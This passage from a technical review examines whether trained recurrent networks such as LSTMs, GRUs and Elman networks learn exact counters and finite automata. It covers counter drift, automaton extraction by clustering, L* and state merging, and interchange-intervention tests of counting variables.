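If U is between 0 and 1, the neuron's value levels off as more brackets open, so a long enough run of closing brackets brings it to zero too soon. If U is above 1, the value grows faster than the count, and the same number of closing brackets no longer brings it back to zero. If U = 1, n opening brackets followed by n closing ones leave a value of n(a + b) when that is positive, so a + b cannot be above zero. With one fewer closing bracket, the value na + (n − 1)b must be positive for every n, so a + b cannot be negative either, and therefore b = −a.

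A counter with U = 1 is an integrator, so its steps have to balance exactly. A network that tracks parity does not need this precision, because its updates can shrink errors, as they do in the tanh neuron. This helps explain how van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks could stay accurate on very long strings.

For a neuron without the ReLU, very short strings are enough to determine the weights. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, 2023) required the neuron to be exactly zero when the brackets balance and non-zero otherwise. The string () gives b = −Ua, and (()) gives Ua(U² − 1) = 0, so U is 1 or −1. The string (( must not give zero, which rules out −1.

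Real networks pass the neuron's value through an output layer that tolerates small errors, so correct answers on short strings no longer prove that the weights are exact. With a threshold of 0.5, a range of weights gives the right answers on all the training strings. In neurons trained on strings of 2, 4 and 8 brackets, the weights came closer to the exact values as the strings got longer, but did not reach them.

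### Why training does not find the exact weights

More training may not remove the remaining error in ReLU networks. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues changed the weights of an exact counter in small steps and measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The exact weights counted best, but nearby weights had a lower loss under both loss functions they tried.

They also took ten networks with the exact weights, which would have got all the strings of 1,000 brackets right, and trained them on strings of up to 50 brackets with the squared-error loss. After this training, the networks got only 1.2 per cent of the 1,000-bracket strings right on average, and the best got 8 per cent.

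Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, extended the result to LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ. They built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every n, using weights of 127 to push the gates to 1. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations and picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out strings. This LSTM was trained on strings with n up to 21 and was correct up to n = 72, after which it began to accept strings with one b too few. A plot of its memory shows a cell whose value rises and falls like a counter and ends slightly below zero.

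The two networks had almost the same training loss, 0.358, and another trained network had a lower one, 0.357. Drift barely raises the loss because of how Lan and colleagues generated their strings. Each string had a 70 per cent chance of growing by another pair at every step, so n reaches 73 with probability 0.7⁷³, about five in a trillion. Even with unlimited data from this source, training would hardly ever penalise the network for failing at that length.

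L1 and L2 regularisation, the standard penalties on large weights, make exact counting harder for an LSTM, because its gates need large weights to get very close to 1. Lan and colleagues compared these penalties with minimum description length (MDL), which adds the bits needed to write down the network to the bits needed to encode the data using it. The exact network had a better MDL score than the trained one, at about 3,900 bits against 5,900. They could only examine small regions around each network, so they could not rule out exact solutions elsewhere that L1 or L2 would favour.

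The most recent of these training experiments, in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025), gave the same result. It started from exact networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and balanced brackets, and gradient descent moved them away from the exact solution with L1, L2 or no penalty. Test loss often rose only slightly, to at most 0.5 per cent above the optimum for aⁿbⁿ and 5 per cent for brackets, but this loss gives long strings little or no weight. A genetic search that minimised description length stayed within 0.1 per cent of the optimum on all three tasks. Gradient descent cannot minimise description length, because the number of bits needed to encode a fraction does not change smoothly with its value.

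### Exact counters by other routes

Proofs from the weights show that some networks count exactly. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) describes small networks that a genetic search evolved under the same measure. For several counting languages, the paper proves that the evolved network accepts only strings in the language. Such a proof covers strings of every length, which no set of test strings can do.

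In *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) instead built a whole-number counter into the networks, with fixed rules for adding and subtracting, so that they only had to learn when to use it. Networks with this counter did better than standard recurrent ones, but their exactness is evidence about the counter rather than about what an ordinary hidden state learns.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses a trained controller and an external memory. It reports exact recovery of a universal interpreter, a program that can run any other program, and proves that the result is correct on inputs of any length. Gradient training can therefore produce exact rules in a suitable design, though this design does not have to hold an unlimited count in its neurons.

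Exact or nearly exact weights can also exist where training has not found them. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra wrote GRU weights directly instead of training them. It found five designs that matched the outputs of a given counting network to within 0.0001 for up to 1,048,576 steps. The counters were modular, with cycles of up to a few hundred, so this does not contradict the argument that a GRU cannot count without limit. But it does mean that the GRU architecture alone cannot explain why trained GRUs do poorly on bounded counts.

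### What a length test can establish

Although one wrong answer on a long string refutes the claim that a network counts exactly, correct answers only limit how large the error can be. The drifting cell could have a δ of 0.0001 and pass every test up to 5,000 pairs. Testing longer strings can't prove that the count is exact, because for any test there is a smaller δ that would pass it.

The choice of strings also matters. *Differentiable Exact Learning* recounts that the 2015 Neural GPU did binary arithmetic on random numbers 100 times longer than those in training. It failed in later tests when a carry had to travel through many digits, which rarely happens with random numbers. For counters, the equivalent precaution is to include deep nesting as well as long strings, and to check answers where the count should return to zero.

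Even a perfect counter eventually fails on a real computer, because numbers are stored with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so a cell that counts in steps of 1 stops there. "Exact" can therefore only mean that the weights produce no drift and that the counter works up to the format's limit.

Nor does passing a length test support premise 4, since the network's answers may not depend on the cell in the plot.

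### Whether approximate counting is still counting

The results support Weiss and colleagues' reply that the LSTM has learned the essence of counting. If the network is a counter with a small drift, it should start by accepting one b too many, and later more, which is what happened. A network that had memorised its training strings would not be expected to fail in that way, or to be right at more than twice the training length. Whether this evidence is enough depends on which conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

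The behavioural claim is false for these LSTMs if the rule covers strings of any length, though it can be true up to a limit. "This network recognises aⁿbⁿ up to n = 256" is precise, and a researcher can test it in full. But a finite automaton can also recognise aⁿbⁿ up to a fixed n, so this behaviour doesn't show that the network has a counter.

State equivalence gives a clear test of the internal claim. In the drifting cell, the start of a string (cell at 0) and the end of 20 balanced pairs (cell at 0.40) should be the same state, since no brackets are open in either case. Six more pairs bring the cell to 0.12 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, and the network reports an open bracket only in the second case. The cell therefore does not contain the counter's states. Instead, the network follows a different rule without error, reporting an open bracket when the number of openings exceeds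 0.98 times the number of closings by more than 0.5.

Abudy and colleagues distinguish an approximation that follows the general rule despite some noise from one that misunderstands the rule. The drift doesn't fit neatly into either category. The cell goes up and down when the rule requires, but the error is in the weights and would remain on a computer with unlimited precision. Nor is it measurement noise in the sense of premise 2, because the cell actually holds 0.40. "Graded variable" is a better description than "counter" or "noise". A defender could correctly answer that the cell is close to a counter, since changing one number from 0.98 to 1 would make it exact. But the experiments that started from exact weights show that ordinary training may move the weights away from exact values.

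The evidence is strongly against exact counting in general, at least for small LSTMs and ReLU networks trained in the usual way on short strings. It does support a more limited claim for LSTMs on balanced brackets. All ten of El-Naggar and colleagues' LSTMs were almost perfect at up to twice the training length, which is useful but well short of exact counting. The evidence doesn't support even this limited claim for ReLU networks. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues trained 35 of them from random weights on balanced brackets with the squared-error loss, and for 23 the loss never fell much below its starting value.

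## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

For a rule with several states, Premise 3 also requires every input symbol to take every state to the right next state. Researchers test this by building a whole automaton from the trained network and comparing it with the rule's automaton. The comparison can be exact because a standard procedure, minimisation, reduces any finite automaton to the unique smallest one that accepts the same strings. It does this by merging all states that accept exactly the same continuations.

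The difficult step is turning vectors into a list of states. Three methods are common, and they differ mainly in what counts as evidence that two histories lead to the same state.

### Clustering hidden states

Clustering treats two histories as the same state if their hidden states lie close together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, describe the usual steps:

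1. Run many strings through the network and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded vectors into K groups with k-means, which places K centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one.
3. For each group and input symbol, count which group the network moves to next, and keep the most frequent transitions.
4. Minimise the resulting automaton.

The researcher has to choose K, and step 3 can hide the fact that hidden states in the same group move to different groups. Suppose that on some symbol, 51 of a group's 100 hidden states move to group A and 49 move to group B. The automaton gets a single arrow to A, just as it would if all 100 had moved there. Even rare exceptions add up over long strings. If 2 per cent of moves at each step go against the recorded arrow, independently of one another, the network follows the arrows for all 50 steps of a string only 36 per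 cent of the time.

An older version of the method divides the space of hidden states into boxes by cutting each neuron's range into equal intervals. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 256 boxes, but 50 give about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried this on GRUs and LSTMs in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They could not complete an automaton in 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished ones often had more than 60,000 states. These automata often agreed with the network on more than 99 per cent of the strings they could process, but they could process almost none of length 1,000. With so many boxes, each hidden state may have had a box to itself, in which case the automaton only recorded what the network had done.

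### Querying the network with L*

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. If it does not, the answer should include a counterexample, which is a string on which they differ.

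The algorithm treats two strings as reaching the same state as long as they give the same answers under every continuation it has tried so far. State equivalence is defined over all possible continuations, but the algorithm checks only a short list. For parity, the list at first contains only the empty continuation, and five membership queries are enough.

| String | Does the network accept it? | What L* concludes |
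|---|---|---|
| (empty) | No | This is the starting state, Even |
| 0 | No | 0 leads from Even back to Even |
| 1 | Yes | 1 leads to a new state, Odd |
| 10 | Yes | 0 leads from Odd back to Odd |
| 11 | No | 1 leads from Odd to Even |

L* now proposes the two-state parity machine. It would propose the same machine for any network that classifies these five strings correctly, regardless of how the network handles longer ones. Nearly all the evidence therefore has to come from the equivalence query, which nobody can answer by checking every string.

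Weiss and colleagues, who also studied the counting LSTMs, check approximately whether a proposed automaton matches the network by using the hidden states to guide a search for counterexamples. They keep a rough division of the hidden-state space into regions, starting with a single region, and run the network and the automaton on the same strings, shortest first. If the two classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.

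A subtler conflict arises when two strings, w₁ and w₂, put the network in the same region but the automaton in different states. L* proposes only minimal automata, so the automaton must give different answers for w₁s and w₂s for some continuation s. The researchers run both extended strings through the network. If either of the network's answers contradicts the automaton's, that string is a counterexample. If both agree, the network distinguishes the two histories, so the region was too coarse and a classifier splits it. The search ends when the regions and the automaton no longer conflict, or when time runs out.

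Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement between the network and the automaton, and every state in the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's actual answers. But the search can stop too early, because a coarse division may hide a difference. In one case the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Merging the states of a tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with far too many states and merge similar ones. They build a tree from a few hundred sample strings, with one state for each prefix. Each state stores the network's answer for that prefix and its hidden state. Two states merge if their answers match and the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 0.99 (an angle of less than about 8 degrees). The merged state keeps the transitions of both. They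 then minimise the resulting automaton.

Merging states lets the automaton process new strings. In a parity network, the hidden states after the empty string and after 0 should be nearly the same. Merging them turns the arrow for 0 into a loop, so the automaton can read 00, 000 and so on even if none of these strings were in the sample.

The threshold of 0.99 suits networks in which every neuron is close to +1 or −1. With 100 such neurons, two patterns that differ in a single neuron have a similarity of 0.98, so only identical patterns merge. In networks with intermediate values, different patterns may also merge. For the language of repeated ab's, a threshold of 0.5 merged so many patterns that the automaton accepted only the empty string. At 0.99 the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states.

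Clustering and merging use the network's hidden states to determine which histories belong together, so a correct automaton from either method is some evidence for the internal claim. L* groups histories using only the network's outputs, and in the version by Weiss and colleagues the hidden states only help to find counterexamples. Its result therefore mainly supports the behavioural claim. Minimisation reduces this difference somewhat, since it discards every internal distinction that doesn't affect the outputs. Someone interested in the network's internals would also want to see the automaton before minimisation.

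### A parity network that becomes a finite machine

The parity study by van Rossem and Saxe is unusually informative because it extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data, not just once at the end. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU neurons and trained on all 2,046 strings of 1 to 10 symbols, with small random starting weights and no penalty on large weights. The researchers treated the hidden state after each string as a state of the automaton. They counted two hidden states as one if the distance between them was less than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden states. They found the transitions between states by running the network one more step.

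While the automaton was growing into a tree of memorised strings, the training error fell but the error on longer strings did not change. When the tree collapsed into a finite machine, the error on longer strings dropped suddenly, at every length at once.

The training objective doesn't reward merging hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe propose that merging results from continuity, meaning that similar hidden states give similar outputs. Suppose two strings both contain an odd number of 1s, and the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly. Moving the misclassified string's hidden state towards the other's improves the network's answer. For some pairs, this is the quickest way to reduce the error.

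They worked this out for two nearby hidden states in any sufficiently flexible smooth network. If d is the distance between the two at the end of training, then

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B is zero only when the two strings have the same correct outputs under every continuation in the training data. If B is not zero, d² is positive and the two hidden states stay apart. If B is zero, d² equals A when A is positive and 0 when A is negative. The states therefore merge only if they agree on all continuations and A is also negative, which happens roughly when

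C < N × Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter string and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor by which the network, with its starting weights, shrinks distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the design. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, the right-hand side doubles for each symbol added to the shorter string. Long strings should therefore merge more easily than short ones, and merging should require enough data and small enough starting weights.

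The experiments fit this account. All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on all future outputs. That number is less impressive than it looks, because two groups of 320 strings would already contain 102,080 pairs. In parity, two strings that agree now also agree after every continuation, so the result means only that no even string merged with an odd one. A network that answers all its training strings correctly could hardly have put an even and an odd string so close together. The researchers found similar behaviour on randomly generated automata with up to seven states, where strings that agree now may disagree later.

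The prediction about length is a better test. Pairs began to merge only when the shorter string passed a certain length, and some eligible pairs beyond that length did not merge, perhaps because they never came close during training. The final automaton therefore had many more than two states. Minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine. This network contains Even and Odd by the definition of state equivalence, with each spread over many separate points.

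Van Rossem and Saxe varied the training data and starting weights of their networks, then tested them on 30 strings of length 100. Accuracy jumped from 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to 100 per cent at the boundary where states began to merge. Every network in the comparison had fitted its training set, but someone who happened to use larger starting weights would have found only the memorised tree in a network of the same design.

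The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the states did not merge simply because all the hidden states were shrinking together while the threshold stayed fixed. A more serious limitation is that the merged hidden states are close but not identical. Small differences between them could still build up, so extracting a finite automaton does not prove that the network is right on every string. Casey's theorem rules out this buildup only by assumption. The correct answers on strings of length 10,000 make such a buildup unlikely for parity.

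### How often extraction succeeds

Most reliability figures come from the Tomita languages, seven small languages over two symbols that have been a benchmark since 1982. One contains all strings without three a's in a row, and another contains all strings with an even number of each symbol. An automaton needs at most five states to recognize any of them. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) used these languages to test how often clustering gives a stable automaton. Like Wang and colleagues, they included second-order networks, which multiply each neuron's value by each entry of the input, so each symbol has its own weight matrix.

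| Study | Networks | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Second-order | Clustering | 50 to 100% of 130 trials per language, average 75% |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU, Tomita languages | L* | 7 of 7 |
| Weiss and colleagues | GRU and LSTM, random automata | L* | 36 of 54 |
| Merrill and Tsilivis | Elman | Merging | 5 of 5 on six languages, 3 of 5 on the seventh |
| Mali and colleagues | Second-order | Clustering | 8 of 10 |
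| Mali and colleagues | LSTM | Clustering | 6 of 10 |
| Mali and colleagues | Elman | Clustering | 5 of 10 |

These rates do not all measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues' 130 trials combined ten random starting values of the hidden state with 13 values of K, from 3 to 15; they were not 130 trained networks. At K = 3, no trial could succeed on a language that needs four states. The starting value had a large effect when K was small but hardly any when K was large, so the 75 per cent rate mostly reflects how sensitive the method is to its settings. Merrill and Tsilivis likewise varied the sample of strings used for extraction across their five runs, not the network's seed.

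On the two hardest languages, Wang and colleagues extracted correct automata only from second-order networks and a closely related design, not from Elman networks, GRUs or LSTMs. Yet Merrill and Tsilivis extracted the correct automata for both languages from Elman networks, even when they used clustering with K = 20. The earlier failures may have been due to the number of clusters, the training or both, so they don't show that Elman networks are unable to form these automata's states.

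Mali and colleagues' figures are closer to a success rate for trained networks, but with ten runs each, a gap between 8 and 5 successes could easily be due to chance. Their result on early stopping is more useful. When they stopped training after five consecutive passes with perfect validation accuracy, success fell to 4 in 10 for LSTMs and 3 in 10 for Elman networks. They counted a run as a failure if it produced no automaton within 1,500 seconds, and networks whose training stopped early tended to give very large automata.

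Merrill and Tsilivis also found that an automaton can become easier to extract after a network has reached perfect accuracy. One of their networks had perfect accuracy on held-out strings after both 2 and 20 passes through the data, but extracting the right automaton took far fewer sample strings after 20. On six of the seven languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued. They suggest that this happens because growing weights push the neurons towards +1 and −1, though they call this speculative.

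A failed extraction can therefore result from the method rather than the network, just as a low probing score can result from the probe. Wang and colleagues trained networks after flipping four of the training labels. In one trial, the network was still about 99 per cent accurate, but the automaton extracted from it with K = 20 matched the network's answers on only 40 per cent of test strings. Larger values of K improved the match.

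### Wrong rules behind perfect test scores

Extraction can also reveal that a network has learned the wrong rule. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced brackets with letters mixed in. Both correctly classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings, which had brackets nested up to 11 deep. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at every depth, so L* produced a series of approximations, and each new counterexample extended the automaton by one more level of nesting.

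For the GRU, the extracted automata handled progressively deeper nesting, up to depth 8. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The final automaton was almost correct for brackets of limited depth, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to accidental features of its training data. Random sampling for counterexamples reached only depth 2 for the GRU and found no such error. Clustering with up to 100 groups produced an automaton that reached about depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

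An LSTM trained on simple email addresses did worse. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search showed that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance. No small automaton seemed to describe the network's behavior. Weiss and colleagues report that such cases were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

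These failures are strong evidence against the behavioural claim, because each one is a specific string that anybody can run through the network. That claim is the easiest of the three to satisfy, yet networks with perfect scores on thousands of test strings can fail it. A tidy plot of one neuron from such a network is therefore a poor reason to believe that the network has learned the rule.

### From automata to programs and real data

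A reader may learn very little from an automaton with hundreds of states, even if it is correct. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) therefore tries to turn recurrent networks into short Python programs. Its method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that solves a task and simplifies the network's weights without changing its answers. It then checks whether the hidden states form clusters that can represent bits or a grid that can represent whole numbers. If they do, MIPS writes the network as a table of transitions and searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

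MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already dropped every task their networks did not learn perfectly, so in the other 30, MIPS failed to extract a rule from a network that had learned the task. The selection also favoured tidy networks, because MIPS trained networks from five seeds at each size, and only one had to succeed.

The successes included parity and binary addition, for which the program kept a carry bit, as Anselmi's network does. Michaud and colleagues proved that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the program, so whether the network also adds very long numbers correctly still has to be tested.

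MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7 and on running totals modulo 4 to 8, though it succeeded for modulo 3. Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states were nearly discrete, but noise or curvature put a few wrong numbers in the table, and no simple formula fits a table with errors. Other networks, such as those that had to report the most common number so far, used continuous variables. MIPS fails on both kinds of network, although Premise 2 is reasonable for the first and false for the second.

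*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction from a short list of symbols to real-number inputs. It replaces the two symbols of the Tomita languages with ranges of real numbers, from 0 to 10 and from −10 to 0, and adapts the merging method so that each arrow covers an interval. All seven automata had the correct number of states and gave the same answers as their networks on every test string. But the researchers chose the ranges themselves, so the method did not have to discover which differences between inputs matter. If two strings pass through the same ranges but get different answers from the network, the ranges are too coarse.

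In 2026, Ginn and colleagues used clustering on real language data to extract transducers for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". A transducer is a finite automaton that also writes an output for each symbol it reads. They found that training a network only to accept or reject strings, as most earlier work had done, did not give well-separated hidden states on difficult real data. So they trained Elman networks to predict every output symbol and penalised weights that could stretch distances between hidden states. When hidden states in one cluster led to different next steps, they split the cluster instead of taking a vote.

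The extracted transducers got between 38 per cent (Tagalog) and 99 per cent (Chichewa) of unseen word forms right. On most languages they did far better than classical algorithms that learn transducers directly from examples. This shows that finite-state rules can be extracted from networks trained on natural data, at least for some languages. The result is weak evidence about ordinary networks, because the researchers changed the training to make the hidden states easier to extract. The scores also measure how well the transducers do the task, not how closely they match the networks.

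These studies used Elman networks, GRUs, LSTMs, second-order networks and similar designs, not the linear recurrent layers found in current language models. The drift that Chung and colleagues measured in affine networks is a reason to be cautious about applying the methods to those layers, because clusters that are well separated on short strings may overlap on longer ones. An automaton extracted from the short strings would then describe the network only up to some length. Howe's repaired networks raise another difficulty. Their transitions followed the automaton even though the original readout failed on long strings, so a method that relied on that readout would have missed them.

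### Checking an extracted machine

K-means finds K groups in any collection of vectors, and L* can propose an automaton after the network answers five queries. Extracting an automaton from a network is therefore not evidence that the network works like one. The result is more informative if researchers also test whether the automaton matches the network on long held-out strings, check whether it stays stable with finer groups, and run the same procedure on an untrained network.

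Fidelity is how often the automaton gives the same answer as the network, and the choice of test strings can greatly inflate it. In the Tomita language that contains only strings of a's, only one of the 1,024 strings of length 10 is valid. If the network is correct, an automaton that rejects everything would have a fidelity of 99.9 per cent on random strings of that length. Clustering has returned such an automaton in practice, for the email network of Weiss and colleagues. A fair test uses similar numbers of accepted and rejected strings and includes near misses.

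The test strings should also be much longer than those used for extraction. On one Tomita language, Wang and colleagues found a fidelity of 1.00 for an Elman network on ordinary test strings. They then took strings of 200 symbols that an Elman network for the same language had classified correctly. For about 96 per cent of the valid ones, they could change one symbol so that the string stayed valid but the network rejected it.

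The drifting bracket counter, whose cell keeps an extra 0.02 after each completed pair, shows why string length and finer groups should be tested together. A researcher could extract an automaton from strings of separate pairs, such as ()()(), by sorting the cell's values into either two wide groups or groups of width 0.02.

| Longest string | Drifting cell, wide groups | Drifting cell, narrow groups | Exact counter, narrow groups |
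|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pairs | 2 states | 21 states | 2 states |
| 20 pairs | 2 states | 41 states | 2 states |
| 25 pairs | 2 states | 51 states | 2 states |

Wide groups produce a two-state machine with a fidelity of 100 per cent on all these strings. At 26 pairs, however, the network's output indicates an open bracket and the machine's does not. With narrow groups, the number of states keeps growing with the length of the strings, which is a sign of the problem before this disagreement appears.

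The warning sign is a number of states that keeps growing, not one that is merely large. One of Blair and Pollack's networks seemed to show such growth on a finer grid. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network had many redundant states, but their number was finite and they reduced to two. If the count depends entirely on the threshold, we learn little about the network from it. When Van Rossem and Saxe counted states in a transformer, a much larger or smaller threshold gave either one state or all possible states at every stage of training.

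The untrained network is the control that published studies most easily omit. Van Rossem and Saxe included it because they extracted automata from the start. Before training, their procedure already returned a small automaton, but its outputs were random. A small number of states was therefore not evidence of learning by itself. The evidence was that the later automaton had the correct transitions and outputs.

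The control is stricter for languages that depend on recent symbols, because Kolen's untrained networks already grouped their hidden states by the last few symbols. For the language of strings that end in ab, such groups have the right transitions before any training and lack only the labels "accept" and "reject". If the researcher takes these labels from the language instead of the network's answers, clustering can return the correct automaton from a network that has learned nothing. The version of clustering that Merrill and Tsilivis describe for comparison takes its labels from the language. This made no difference for their networks, which were perfectly accurate, but it would hide the failure of an inaccurate network.

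## Intervening on the hidden state

Premise 4 is that the network's output depends on the variable. A probe cannot establish this, because Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons most useful to a probe are not always the ones a model uses. Removing a neuron does not test the change that the rule describes. An interchange intervention instead sets the variable to a specific new value, and the proposed rule predicts what the new output should be.

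### Moving a count from one input to another

Suppose a network reads a sequence of items and a go signal, and must then produce one response per item, followed by an end marker. A simple program for this task adds 1 to a count for each item, subtracts 1 for each response and stops when the count reaches 0. To test whether the network uses such a count, a researcher runs it on two inputs, the source and the target, and pauses it partway through each.

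| | Read so far | Count | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Three items | 3 | More items or the go signal |
| Target | One item, the go signal, one response | 0 | End marker |
| Target with the source's count | As for the target | 3 | Three responses, then the end marker |

The researcher copies the part of the source's hidden state that supposedly holds the count into the target's hidden state, leaves the rest unchanged and lets the network continue. The program predicts three more responses. If the network stops immediately, its output does not depend on the copied part. If it behaves as though more items were coming, the intervention has also changed the phase of the task, which the program stores separately. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network does what the program predicts.

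The test is informative only when it copies one variable from the source run to the target run and leaves the others unchanged. Copying the entire hidden state would prove nothing, because a recurrent network's future outputs depend only on its hidden state and the remaining inputs. Given the same remaining inputs, the target run would produce the same outputs as the source run.

### Distributed alignment search

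A variable can lie along directions that combine many neurons, so researchers usually have to learn which directions to swap. An alignment map is the invertible function that turns the hidden state into the variables of the proposed program. In the basic form of distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that Atticus Geiger and others introduced, the map is a rotation Q. Each swap has three steps:

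1. Rotate both hidden states, which gives z = Qh for the source and for the target.
2. Replace the target's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network continue from there.

As a formula, this is

h(new) = Q⁻¹[(1 − D) Q h(target) + D Q h(source)]

where D is a matrix that selects the coordinates to swap. At first nobody knows the right rotation. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's outputs after the swaps match the program's as closely as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new swaps.

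The two messy memory cells that hold s + u and s − u show why the rotation helps. If the target has s = +1 and u = +3, its cells are 4 and −2. If the source has s = −1 and u = −3, its cells are −4 and 2. Rotating by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to s and another proportional to u. Replacing the target's s coordinate with the source's and rotating back gives cells of 2 and −4, which is the hidden state for s = −1 and u = +3. Copying only the first cell would give −4 and −2, which corresponds to s = −3 and u = −1, a combination that never occurs.

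### Two programs for the same counting task

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) applied DAS to GRUs and LSTMs trained on the matching task above. Each input had 1 to 20 items, and they left out inputs with 4, 9, 14 or 17 items during training to check that the networks could generalise. The Multi-Object version had three kinds of item and a separate response symbol. The Single-Object version had one kind of item. In the Same-Object version, one symbol served as both item and response, so the symbol alone did not determine whether the network should count up or down. They trained networks with five random seeds for each condition and analysed networks that were more than 99 per cent accurate.

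They compared two programs. The Up-Down program, described above, keeps one count and a record of the phase. The Up-Up program counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal. Both programs give the same outputs on every ordinary input, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them, but they differ in which variables can be swapped.

In one LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons visibly rose and fell with the count. Grant and colleagues swapped the values of both, and the network then behaved as the Up-Down program predicted only 39.9 per cent of the time. The errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Even that score probably overstates the neurons' role, because some swaps pair equal counts and so require no change in behaviour. Swapping hidden states had little effect in transformers trained on the same task, yet swaps for the count still scored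 11 to 13 per cent.

A learned linear map that swapped a single direction across all 20 neurons scored 82.6 per cent in the same LSTM. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because training fitted the direction to thousands of example swaps, while the researchers chose the neurons from a plot. Still, the neurons that seemed to hold the count were clearly not enough to control it. Many individual neurons carried both the count and the phase.

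Most tests used networks with 128 neurons and swapped either 16 or half of the coordinates, whichever worked better. A swap counted as successful only if every later response and the end marker were correct. The table gives IIA in per cent for the count in the Up-Down program and the item count in the Up-Up program. The linear maps are more flexible than rotations because their coordinates need not be at right angles in the hidden state.

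| Network and task | Up-Down, rotation | Up-Up, rotation | Up-Down, linear map | Up-Up, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 94.6 | 48.1 | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 99.3 | 54.2 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| GRU, Same-Object | 37.0 | 25.0 | 99.1 | 97.4 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 95.8 | 86.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

On the Multi-Object task, rotations clearly favour the Up-Down program. This is good evidence for premise 4, since swapping one part of the hidden state changes the number of responses by the right amount without changing the phase. But linear maps score over 95 per cent for both programs in three of the four rows, so they barely distinguish between the programs.

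### How a linear map can fit both programs

Grant and colleagues point out that the single count in the Up-Down program is the difference between the two counts in the Up-Up program. The single count can therefore be computed from the two, but recovering the two requires extra information, because a hidden state that held only the difference would not determine how many items there had been.

Suppose a network has two neurons. The first holds c, the number of items minus the number of responses, and the network stops when c reaches 0. The second holds r, the number of responses so far, which has no effect on what the network does. This network follows the Up-Down program.

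| | c | r | Items, c + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: eight items | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Target: three items, one response | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Under the Up-Up program, raising the target's item count from 3 to 8 after one response should leave 8 − 1 = 7 responses. A linear map can use c + r and r as its coordinates, so the swap changes the target's coordinates from (3, 1) to (8, 1). Inverting the map gives c = 7, and the network makes seven more responses. The same map works for every other swap of either count, so the Up-Up program has an IIA of 100 per cent on a network that never compares the two counts.

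A rotation cannot do this. If c + r is one of its directions, the other must be c − r, which is 1 for the target. After the swap, c + r = 8 and c − r = 1, so c is 4.5 instead of 7. This is why rotations separate the two programs better in the table. A high IIA does not show whether the trained networks contain an idle number like r.

### What the fall in IIA means for "discrete"

In the Multi-Object GRUs, with rotations, IIA fell fairly smoothly with larger counts and with larger differences between the source's and target's counts. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count a graded, symbol-like variable. If the errors of a discrete variable came from unrelated noise, they would be about equally common for all values. People show a pattern similar to the GRUs', since they are slower to compare numbers that are large or close together.

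At least two mechanisms could produce such a fall, and only one of them requires the network's memory to be graded.

The first is drift. Suppose the drifting bracket counter did this task, adding 1.00 for each item and subtracting 0.98 for each response. After 20 items and ten responses, the cell holds 10.2. If a researcher copies that value into a run that is still reading items, and ten more items follow, the cell reaches 20.2. After 20 responses it holds 0.6, still above the threshold of 0.5, so the network makes one response too many. Drift never causes this failure when counts are small, but swaps can expose it on inputs no longer than those in training, because they join two histories that each contribute some error.

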